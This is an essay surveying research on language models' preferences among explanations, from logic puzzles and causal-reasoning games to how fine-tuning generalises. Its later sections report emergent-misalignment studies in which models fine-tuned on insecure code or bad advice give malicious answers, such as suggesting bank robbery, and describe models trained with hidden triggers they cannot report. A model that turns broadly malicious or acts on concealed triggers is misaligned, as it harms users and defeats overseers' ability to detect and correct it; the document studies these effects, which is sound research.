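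The gomper answer is the most revealing of these examples because the model had already found the simplest explanation, then added four words and another assumption that explained nothing new. A model with a strong bias towards short answers would have stopped after the first sentence. In the tiger example, the best answer is also shorter, at 12 words against the rival's 20. Failures like these are therefore evidence against both a plain bias towards fewer words and a bias towards fewer assumptions.

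These puzzles don't show whether a model would favour the explanation with fewer words or the one with the shorter program if the two conflicted. The quality score measures neither words nor program length, but the hypotheses all have much the same form, so an answer with more of them is usually longer on every measure. No puzzle offers a hypothesis like "a witch did it", which takes few words but would need a long program to describe what a witch is.

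In many of the other failures, the model may not have found the simpler explanation. With 47 facts to keep track of, a model could write separate rules for rats and squirrels because it didn't notice that both are rodents. The steep fall in accuracy as height increases is consistent with this. A fairer test of preference would show the model both answers and ask it to choose, as Sun and Saparov did with people.

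A narrow answer can also be a cautious one. "Dalpists are rainy" covers gergits, which nobody in the puzzle has observed. It implies that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are all rainy, so it can't be more probable than those three claims together. Sun and Saparov give a Bayesian argument for their score, but it compares whole theories by their starting axioms and assumes that a theory with fewer axioms has a higher prior probability. Without that assumption, the narrower answer can be reasonable. Caution doesn't justify the extra sentence about dropants, though, because that sentence follows from the one before it.

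### Shortest rules for rewriting strings

*InductionBench*, a benchmark by Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), comes closer to measuring program length. A model receives strings of letters before and after a hidden set of rules has rewritten them, and has to state the rules in a fixed notation. One rule might change "c" to "b" whenever it follows "ab". Each puzzle has a unique shortest set of rules, and the prompt asks for that set.

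Compatibility, like weak accuracy, is the share of answers whose rules reproduce every example. Precision is the share of the model's rules that belong to the shortest set. A model could get perfect compatibility by writing a separate rule for every example, but its precision would then be very low.

In one hard setting with four letters and three rules that could depend on up to four letters at a time, five of the six models never produced a compatible set. The sixth, o3-mini, did so in 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the type of rule. Its overall compatibility was 5.69% on a scale that gives most weight to the hardest puzzles and 33.93% on one that gives them less. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

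The types of error are of more lasting interest. Some models replaced the rule about "ab" with three rules, for "c" after "aab", after "bab" and after "cab". They listed the cases without finding the pattern, like an answer that lists rats and squirrels separately. However, Hua and colleagues found more rules that were too general, such as one that changes "c" to "b" after any "b". That rule is shorter than the correct one, but it doesn't fit the examples. The models' rules were sometimes too simple and sometimes too complicated, which suggests difficulty in finding the right rule more than a consistent bias towards simplicity or complexity.

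Extra examples also lowered compatibility, almost to zero when a prompt contained four or five times the minimum needed. Repeating the same examples lowered it much less, so prompt length was not the main cause. Hua and colleagues take this to mean that new evidence confuses the models. But compatibility requires the rules to fit every example in the prompt, so each new example can also expose a wrong rule. This stricter test may explain part of the drop.

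### How people weigh the number of causes

Psychologists have used invented illnesses to test people's preference for explanations with few causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007), an alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only sore minttels and a Humel infection causes only purple spots. Most people say the alien has Tritchet's syndrome.

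This is sensible if all three illnesses are equally rare. If each independently affects one alien in 100, only one in 10,000 has both Morad's and Humel, so Tritchet's is 100 times as probable as the pair. But people still tend to choose Tritchet's when it affects only one alien in 20,000, which makes the pair twice as probable. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, say that people switched only when the pair was at least ten times as probable, though another account of the same experiments gives a factor of four.

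Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to set their priors when they have no clear information about probabilities. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest this is because people may assume diseases are rare, and therefore that having one is likelier than having two. In line with this, *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* reports that simplicity had little or no effect on people's estimates when the experimenters stated the joint probability of the causes. The number of facts an explanation covered had the largest effect.

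It also matters which causes we count. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number it leaves unexplained. "She had flu, which turned into pneumonia" and "She had asthma and pneumonia" both mention two illnesses, but the first is simpler if we count only unexplained causes, because it leaves only the flu unexplained.

In some experiments, people prefer explanations with more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer describe a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues in which people evaluated explanations of why China's population hadn't fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. They preferred an answer that combined several reasons, including exemptions for rural families and longer lives, to answers that gave only some of them. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544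 adults, people strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when there was one effect and either explanation was sufficient, and it reversed in another arrangement of causes.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, use Bayesian reasoning to account for why people sometimes prefer simple explanations and sometimes complex ones. Simple explanations generally have higher prior probabilities, but complex ones often fit the data better. Lim and Oppenheimer propose instead that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. In one of their experiments, people read about a university's good year, described with either one success or three. Similar stories covered a company, a baseball team and an employee. People expected a satisfying explanation to have a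 complexity of 4.95 after one detail and 5.59 after three, on a scale from 1 to 9. The difference is statistically reliable but small.

Neither account justifies the extra hypotheses in Sun and Saparov's puzzles. Adding a reason to the answer about China may explain more of what happened, but adding "Every dropant is rainy" to an answer that already covers every gomper explains nothing more.

### Any one cause, or all of them

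Researchers use a toy machine from developmental psychology to test another preference about causes. The machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. One blicket is enough under the "any" rule, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be there at once. The player tries different combinations and then says which objects are blickets.

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a text game for language models. The models did worse under the "all" rule, across model families and prompts. The rule itself was not harder, since a program that always chose the most informative test solved both versions every time, in about the same number of steps. GPT-4o still did worse under the "all" rule when it read that program's results instead of running its own tests.

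Adults have a similar bias. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the "any" rule as simpler, but it is not clear by what measure. The two rules take about the same number of words to state, they involve the same blickets, and a program for one needs "or" where the other needs "and". The "any" rule is simpler only as an explanation of a single event, because one object is enough to explain why the light came on. The rule may also just be more familiar, in which case the preference reflects what usually happens, or what people usually write about, more than simplicity.

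Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, argue that the "all" rule takes more tests to establish than the "any" rule, because when two objects together turn the machine on, either might have done it alone. In their experiment, adults averaged 9.6 tests under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the "any" rule. But the two rules are mirror images. Suppose two of four objects are blickets. Under the "any" rule, a player can place each object on the machine by itself, and the blickets are the two that turn it on. Under the "all" rule, a player can start with all four objects on the machine and remove each in turn, putting it back before removing the next, and the blickets are the two whose removal turns the machine off. Both methods take four tests. The "all" rule takes longer only for players who begin with single objects, because none of those four tests turns the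 machine on and they then have to try combinations.

Samiei and colleagues gave six models 24 games under each rule, and 51 adults played under each. The table shows how many identified both the blickets and the rule correctly.

| Player | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
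| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |
| Adults | 67% | 94% |

Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally stay below the best people on the "all" rule, but they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. The bias is common among models but not universal. GPT-5's gap between the rules was only two games, and in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent solved the basic versions of both rules in every run.

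GX-Chen and colleagues found a way to remove the models' difficulty with the "all" rule. They had a model list many hypotheses before starting, treated them all as equally likely, and told the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, performance was no worse under the "all" rule. The models could therefore represent and test that rule, and their original difficulty seems to have come from giving it a low prior.

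Language models don't share every human bias about causes. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler alone could have wet it. If each had a 50% chance beforehand, the wet lawn raises the chance that the sprinkler was on to 67%. Learning that it rained lowers that chance back to 50%, because the rain already explains the water. People typically lower their estimate too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on such problems and reports that most of the models don't make this mistake. People seem to allow for causes that the problem doesn't mention, while most models stick more closely to the stated rules.

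### Giving up a favoured hypothesis

A preference for one kind of hypothesis does less harm if evidence can overturn it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether it could, using an experiment that psychologists had already run on children and adults. The player first sees evidence that the machine follows the "all" rule, and then sees new objects whose results fit either rule. Four-year-olds applied the "all" rule to the new objects. Most of the models, like most adults, went back to the "any" rule.

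*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models look for evidence against their own guesses, using a game adapted from one that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, and learns whether those fit. It can repeat this 45 times. The first three numbers always fit several plausible rules. For example, 79, 43 and 31 fit both "all are prime" and "contains a prime".

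Suppose the hidden rule is "contains a prime" and the model guesses "all prime". If it keeps proposing primes, it will get "yes" every time and never discover its mistake. It needs to try something like 8, 9 and 7, which breaks its own rule but fits the hidden one. Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests that broke the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. In Wason's study, this ratio averaged 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. All eleven models had ratios below 1, from 0.14 to 0.72, so they mostly chose tests that fitted their guesses.

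Testing examples that fit the guess can still refute it if the guess is broader than the hidden rule, because some of those examples can get a "no". But Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad hidden rules, so a model that started with a narrow guess needed to try examples outside it. The error doesn't look like a bias towards brevity, since narrow guesses are often wordier. In Wason's original game, the numbers were 2, 4 and 6, and the guess "even numbers that go up by two" is longer than the correct rule, "increasing numbers".

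Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but longer reasoning did not raise the ratio. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The reasoning probably helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

Two instructions designed for people worked better. One was to take a property of the last test and try the opposite. The other was to find two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. Averaged over both instructions, the success rate of the six models that reasoned before answering rose from 42% to 56%. The five that answered immediately did slightly better with the first instruction and slightly worse with the second.

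Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed when told to try opposites. The trained models also did better at the blicket game without that instruction. The training carried over to competition mathematics, where a model was told when its answer was wrong and could try again up to five times. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, up from 33% before the training. Qwen3-32B went from 73% to 80%, a gain that could be due to chance.

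## Do language models favour explanations that appeal to minds?

In the previous section's puzzles, verbal length and program length seldom favour different explanations. They do when one explanation appeals to a mind. "The wind wanted the door open" has six words, while "The pressure outside was higher than the pressure inside" has nine. But simulating a wind that has wants, like simulating Thor, would take a much longer program than simulating air pressure.

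A model that weighed hypotheses by verbal length should therefore overrate wants and intentions as explanations of mindless events. Rocks, rivers and weather make the best test cases, because when people are present, one more mind may add little program length, and a person often is the cause. The prediction also applies only when the explanation that appeals to a mind is shorter. "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides" has eleven words, and so does "The Earth has a moon because something hit the young Earth". If a model preferred the first, verbal length could not be the reason.

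### Two triangles and a disc

The classic study of how readily people see minds is Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They used cardboard cut-outs to make a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Thirty-four undergraduate women watched it twice and wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men and a girl.

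The exception wrote almost entirely about shapes entering and leaving a rectangle, although she called the large triangle "he" near the end. Her report is shorter than the typical story that Heider and Simmel print, but it leaves out the fight between the triangles, which would have taken a long list of collisions and retreats to describe geometrically. Heider and Simmel also used some words for human actions in their own summary, because a purely geometrical one "would be too complicated". Unlike "a witch did it", which saved no bits on the alternating digits, "they fight" shortens the description of the movements because it leads the reader to expect repeated collisions.

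The viewers weren't clearly wrong either, since Heider and Simmel had arranged every movement by hand. Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 other women, and all but two still described human actions, though their stories varied much more. Nobody had planned the reversed movements as a story, so this looks like a better test of whether people are too ready to explain things by appealing to minds. But the questions included "What kind of a person is the big triangle?", which could lead viewers to describe the shapes as people.

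### Purposes in nature

To explain something teleologically is to explain it by its purpose. *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (Kelemen, 1999) found that children in the first, second and fourth grades were more likely than adults to explain the properties of living and nonliving natural things this way.

Adults also accept unscientific purpose-based explanations of nature, especially when rushed. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston had physical scientists judge such explanations, some of them with only 3.2 seconds per statement. Time pressure raised acceptance by 14 percentage points, but made a difference of only 3 points on control statements. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) cite such results as evidence that purpose-based explanations may take less mental effort.

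Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, doubt that the time limit shows this. The table gives their first study's results for the 200 people who passed the checks.

| Kind of statement | Example | Accepted with no time limit | Accepted within 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose in nature | The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides | 38% | 55% |
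| False control | Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark | 5% | 14% |
| True control | Alarm clocks beep in order to wake people up | 95% | 90% |

Roberts and colleagues conclude that hurried people accept more false statements of every kind. In percentage points, acceptance rose more for statements that attribute purposes to nature than for the false controls. But the odds of acceptance only doubled for the purpose statements and roughly tripled for the controls, so which rose more depends on the scale. Response times support their conclusion more strongly. People with no time limit took about as long to reject a purpose statement (4.5 seconds) as to accept one (4.4 seconds). If they accepted purposes by default and had to suppress the impulse, rejecting should take longer.

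The results without a time limit are a better baseline for language models because they do not depend on this dispute. Adults with unlimited time accepted 38% of the purpose statements about nature, compared with 5% of the other false statements. However, they may not have been attributing these purposes to a mind. Someone who agrees that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe may mean only that animals depend on trees.

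### What tests on language models have found

Direct tests are scarce. No published study appears to have given language models statements like Kelemen's about purpose in nature, or asked them to choose whether an agent or a mechanism caused an ambiguous event. The closest evidence comes from studies that use moving shapes.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, describe what happened in twelve clips of two triangles. In four clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the last four the triangles drift independently. The models received 16 numbered frames from each clip on a single sheet. Three other language models scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the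 triangles.

The models averaged 2.31 on the clips with persuasion and deceit, far below the 4.3 that typical adults score. Every model scored lower than the adults, from Grok 4.3 at 1.00 to Gemini 3.5 Flash at 3.08. On the clips of drifting triangles, the models averaged 0.92, and the gaps that Zhang and colleagues report between models and adults imply an adult score of about 0.5. The models thus attributed much less intention than people did to the clips animated to show it, and perhaps slightly more to the drifting triangles.

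A general bias towards minds would have raised both scores. The results look more like those of a viewer who can't see the movement well and hedges. Five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the persuasion clips, less to the chases and the least to the drifting when the frames had numbers, but none did when the numbers were missing. Four of the models saw the frames in reverse order as well, and their average for the persuasion clips barely changed, from 2.65 to 2.56. Heider and Simmel's viewers, by contrast, told quite different stories when the film ran backwards.

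In a control that bears on priors, the same four models saw one still frame from each clip. Their average for the drifting triangles rose from 0.98 to 1.48, while the averages for chases and persuasion were 1.98 and 1.96. A still frame contains no movement, so these scores suggest what the models assume about two triangles before they see them move. They seem to expect some purpose, and to drop part of that expectation when they see aimless drifting. But the expectation is reasonable, because the prompt said that the frame came from an animation, and most animations are about something. The control also used only one trial per model and clip. Human raters scored the adults' descriptions while language models scored the models', which further weakens the comparison with people.

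In an older study, *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues tested whether purpose affects how models classify things. They asked GPT-3 and an open model, BLOOM, about scientists who turn one thing into another. In one case, a transformed chicken still looks like a chicken but no longer produces eggs, and instead helps decompose organic matter, as a worm does. The model had to say whether it was now a chicken or a worm. A change of purpose made GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to name the new thing, while a change of appearance added only 11. For BLOOM, the figures were 15 and 6.

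The items included lightning, clouds, soil and the sun, and purpose mattered for these too, though less than for artefacts such as beds. But the researchers got the purposes by asking GPT-3 questions like "What is the purpose of a chicken?", which assume that a chicken has one. A model can also classify clouds by what they do without attributing their formation to a purpose. The study therefore offers little evidence about explanations. Both models are also very old now.

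### What could produce a preference for minds

If a better test did find that models overrate minds, verbal length would be only one possible reason.

A model that favours explanations appealing to minds might be imitating people. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the success and the biases of these models both come from how well they approximate the statistics of human language. People have written a great deal about gods and spirits. An article in the magazine Nautilus describes research in which 96% of societies had supernatural explanations for disease and 90% for natural hazards, but only 26% for theft, where a human culprit is easier to find. A model that imitated these beliefs should favour supernatural agents more when explaining disease or natural hazards than when explaining theft. I expect the effect to be weaker than the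 percentages suggest, because they are shares of societies, and most training text is not about traditional beliefs.

People also use the language of purpose without believing in a purpose. Werth and Allchin (2020), in *Teleology's long shadow*, find such language throughout biology, from molecules to ecology. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* gives the example that coronavirus spreads "so that the virus can replicate and survive". A biologist could write that as shorthand for natural selection. Such phrases have a short text code length because they are common, and a model might choose them for that reason while making exactly the same predictions as a mechanical explanation.

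Or the preference might be correct. If a shop window breaks at night, a person may well have broken it, and favouring that explanation reflects a good prior. Robots and software make poor test cases because people design them for purposes, so an explanation that mentions a purpose is often right.

Training could also hide a preference for explanations that appeal to minds. Companies train chat models to give accurate answers, which probably discourages them from blaming witches and angry gods. A chat model that rejects witchcraft might still overrate ordinary human plots, which it hasn't been trained to reject. A persona learned in fine-tuning could also shift its answers towards or away from such explanations.

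### A test with matched pairs

Suppose a farmer finds a gate open in the morning, and a model has to choose between "A neighbour opened the gate" and "A gust opened the gate". Both sentences have five words. To match their text code lengths too, a researcher can use an open model to measure each sentence after the same story, and swap words until the lengths are nearly equal. The match holds only for that model, so each model needs its own set of pairs. The researcher should have the model answer with the letter A or B, so that paraphrases don't affect the choice, and present each pair in both orders to control for position.

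The story then has to make the two explanations fit equally well. It could say that the neighbour passes on one night in ten, a strong gust blows on one night in ten, and either leaves the gate open half the time. Ignoring the few nights with both, the correct probability for each explanation is about 50%. If gusts are three times as common, the neighbour's probability should fall to about 25%. A model with a constant bias towards agents would miss both figures predictably. For example, if it multiplied the neighbour's odds by 1.5, it would give him 60% in the first case and 33% in the second.

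A single story can't establish a general preference for agents, because the model's choice may reflect what it has learned about gates. With 200 different stories, a model with no preference would choose the agent at least 60% of the time in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

The rival accounts predict different results.

| Account | Balanced, matched pairs | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal length | No preference | Extra words make the model choose an explanation less often |
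| Common phrasing | No preference | Rarer words have the same effect, even with the word count fixed |
| Correct base rates | No preference | Changing the stated frequencies moves the answer by the right amount |
| Imitation of human beliefs | The agent, on topics where writers often blame agents | The preference varies with the topic |
| Training against supernatural claims | No preference against neighbours | With a ghost in place of the neighbour, the chat version objects more than the base version |

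Stating the frequencies may remove a bias, as it largely did with people's preference for simple explanations. The test therefore also needs stories without numbers, about events whose causes have known frequencies. Wildfires would work, because both people and lightning start them and fire services keep records. A model that attributed a larger share of wildfires to people than the records show would be overestimating the role of agents.

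A follow-up question can help show whether the model's choice reflects a belief about the cause or only a preference for certain words. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes Heider's view that intentional action shows equifinality, meaning that it reaches the same end by different means. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) gives the example of a driver who intends to go home and would still get there by another road if the usual one were closed. So after the model has chosen an explanation for the open gate, we can add that the farmer fits a latch that a hand can lift but the wind can't, and ask whether the gate will open again. If a neighbour wants the gate open, it should be open again before long, but if gusts were responsible, it should stay shut. A model that picks the neighbour and then predicts a shut gate probably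 chose that explanation for its wording.

The same approach would work with shapes. Models have probably read about the original film, which researchers have cited thousands of times, so the clips should be new. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes 32 new videos, and Gordon and Roemmele (2014) built a tool for making more. But people designed those videos to tell stories. To test whether models overrate explanations that appeal to minds, researchers would need movements generated by a simple program with no story behind them.

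Matched pairs could rule out verbal length as the cause of a preference, but they would have trouble confirming that program length is the cause. If the example changes from the farm gate to a hatch on a lifeless moon, the background no longer contains minds that an explanation can reuse, so a model that favours shorter programs should give far less weight to an agent. But a model that has only learned that visits to lifeless moons are rare would also give an agent less weight.

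Imitation is also hard to separate from a bias the network would have had anyway. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the training text. They could, for instance, train two small models on the same material but remove the explanations that appeal to minds from one copy. If only the model trained on the edited copy lacked the preference, the preference came from the text.

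## Does fine-tuning teach the rule that is shortest to say?

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The examples usually fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or bad advice about everything. Both rules fit the training data because every example is medical, but they lead to different answers on other topics. If the model also starts giving bad advice about money, it has learned more than the narrow rule.

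In several well-known experiments, the model learned the broad rule, possibly because that rule takes fewer words to state. If so, verbal length does affect what a network learns during fine-tuning.

### Insecure code and old bird names

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it did not appear in two controls, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

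*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result with code and with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

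In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on outdated bird names, answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Each example asks for a species of bird, and the answer is one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use.

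Counting the words in each rule predicts the result for only one of the two cases, bird names and medical advice, unless we choose the wording after seeing the result. For bird names, the broad rule is "The speaker is from the nineteenth century". It is short because the model already has a concept of that century, including its inventions, opinions and style of writing. The narrow rule is just as short when written with an exception, as in "Use old names, but only for birds", since both sentences have seven words. It can also be written without one as "Use old bird names", which has only four words and doesn't cover other topics. A word count would then favour the narrow rule. For medical advice it favours the broad rule, since "Give bad advice" is a word shorter than "Give bad medical advice".

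### Why broad misalignment is easier to learn

A network may still need something like an exception, even if the English sentence doesn't. To give bad advice only about medicine, it has to behave differently on medical questions while keeping its other answers unchanged. In the forum post *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues measured how much harder this is than giving bad advice in general.

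They first fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not easily remove the general misalignment while keeping the bad medical advice. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Eliminating the broad misalignment took about twelve good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

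Turner and colleagues had more success when they penalised the model during training for changing its probabilities on similar questions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The network could therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training did not lead to it.

They then compared the narrow and broad solutions. Fine-tuning adds a set of numbers to the network, and the researchers scaled these up and down while recording the loss on the medical data. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, typically with smaller numbers. When they added random noise, the narrow solution's loss rose faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became broadly misaligned again.

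In a two-part code, a hypothesis can win because it is shorter or because it fits the data better. The broad solution has both advantages if smaller weights count as a shorter description, as they do under a prior that favours small weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate a simplicity bias. As a reader of the post pointed out, the comparison of losses is also slightly unfair, because the narrow solution had to meet an extra requirement during training. The return to broad misalignment is better evidence, because the penalty had been removed by then.

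A rule about everything can fit medical data better than a rule about medicine. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that this is because a narrow solution needs an "if medical" gate, which sometimes fails. Suppose the training answer has a probability of 0.9 when the gate opens and 0.01 when it stays shut. Each failure adds about 6.5 bits to the loss, so a gate that misses one medical question in 20 adds about a third of a bit per answer on average. A model without a gate avoids this extra loss. One reader doubted that a model would miss many medical questions, but another replied that some are unclear, such as a question about jaw pain, which could be medical or dental.

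The training data also don't reward a model for learning an exception for other topics, which would take up bits without lowering the loss. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) proposes that a model learns a constant bias towards the subject of its training data because every example shares that subject, so always applying the bias lowers the loss.

The comments also contain the clearest statement of the verbal explanation. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice after receiving a short instruction. One reader argued that a two-sentence instruction should be easier to absorb than a conditional rule, which would take slightly longer to state. But the same reader also gave a reason that doesn't depend on English, which is that a conditional rule requires the network to link its output to a feature of the question, while a change of personality does not.

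Neither reason explains one of Turner and colleagues' side results. A model trained repeatedly on about four different examples could learn the narrow behaviour, though it gave bad medical advice much less often. With so little data, a two-part code should favour the rule that takes the fewest bits even more strongly, and that should favour the broad rule. Memorising four answers may have taken fewer bits than learning either rule.

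Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run had much less broad misalignment than another unless its training loss was clearly higher. This suggests that the preference for the broad solution doesn't depend on one particular schedule.

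### When the narrow rule wins

Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, and put the name Michael before each request. After fine-tuning on 600 examples of old bird names, the models had learned to use the old names, but they gave nineteenth-century answers to at most 10% of unrelated questions with Michael's name in front.

The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a modern name. The share of Michael's unrelated questions with nineteenth-century answers rose to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma, while the share for other names stayed low. (A language model judged the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient.)

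They explain this with a regression. When every example has both a request for a bird and the name Michael, the model can link the old style to either one. Let n_old be the number of old-name examples and n_new the number of modern ones. Let a be the cost of linking the style to the type of request, and c the cost of linking it to Michael. If the modern examples use the same requests, the strength of the link to Michael is

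L = 1 / (1 + c/n_old + c/(a + n_new))

Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 old names and no modern ones, L is about 3%, so the model links the old style almost entirely to bird requests. Adding 100,000 modern names raises L to about 76%, because many bird requests now have modern answers and only the name predicts the old-style ones.

In English, "if the user is Michael" and "if the question is about birds" are about equally long. In the regression, the first link carries a penalty 30 times as large as the second. Clarke and colleagues assume a large difference because a name should change the network's internal activity much less than a type of request does. They did not measure the factor of 30, and they present the regression only as a possible explanation. It still shows how two conditions of similar length in words could carry very different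 penalties in a network.

Verbal length also can't explain why the old names alone changed GPT-4.1 so much more than the small models, since the English rules are the same for all of them. GPT-4.1 may have a stronger concept of the nineteenth century, but the models differ in many other ways.

### One sentence in the training prompt

Adding an English sentence to the training prompts can change which rule a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned to do both. But when the researchers began every training prompt with "You always speak in Spanish" and left that sentence out after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

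The sentence already makes the Spanish likely, so changing the model's general behaviour can reduce the training loss only slightly. For example, if the sentence raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the largest possible further reduction in loss on that word falls from 6.6 bits to 0.07.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in their prompts still learned to write insecure code but seldom became broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues think the educational framing in Betley's control worked the same way, by giving the model a reason for the flawed code.

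These results don't clearly support the verbal explanation, because the length of the prompt mattered little. The six-word sentence about malice worked, and so did a 38-word prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed. In a separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt's effect on training depends on how strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes traits that prompts could bring out only weakly, even though the prompts described them in plain English.

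Tan and colleagues' best test of this used two made-up associations. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then used those sentences while training the model on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals. Both sentences have three words, and neither describes a habit to an ordinary reader. They had an effect because the model had learned what to associate with each name, much as "Fnord" can stand for a witch only if the listener has learned the code.

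### Putting a learned rule into words

If a model can state the rule it learned, the statement might have helped it choose the rule. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that models can state rules they learned in training. One model was trained on the distances between known cities and an unnamed city, spread over many examples, and could then say that the unnamed city was Paris. Another, trained on the results of single coin flips, could say whether the coin was biased. A third could define a function after training only on pairs of inputs and outputs. No training example stated the answer, and the models did not write out any reasoning before giving it.

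*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) found a simple cause for several results of this kind. In Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning often had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's internal activity. When the training examples were safe choices, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding such a vector also changed how the model described its attitude to risk. The vector could therefore cause both the behaviour and the description, so the description need not have guided the learning.

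A model may also learn a rule without being able to report it. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The fine-tuned model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger.

One English rule can also have several solutions inside the network. For a codename that stood for London, the obvious steering vector is the difference between the network's activity for "London" and for the codename. The vectors that Gemma learned for rules of this type had little in common with the obvious ones, and retraining from a different random start produced a different vector. There may therefore be no single short solution inside the network.

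### Short in features or short in words

In these experiments, the favoured rule may be easy to learn because the network can reuse features it already has. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to some property of the text, such as malice or the nineteenth century. Such a rule will often also be short to state in English, since people have words for many of the same properties.

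*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how this could work in a simple type of network. Under some starting conditions, the cost of a fine-tuned solution is the sum, over all features, of

(amount used)² / (strength after pretraining)

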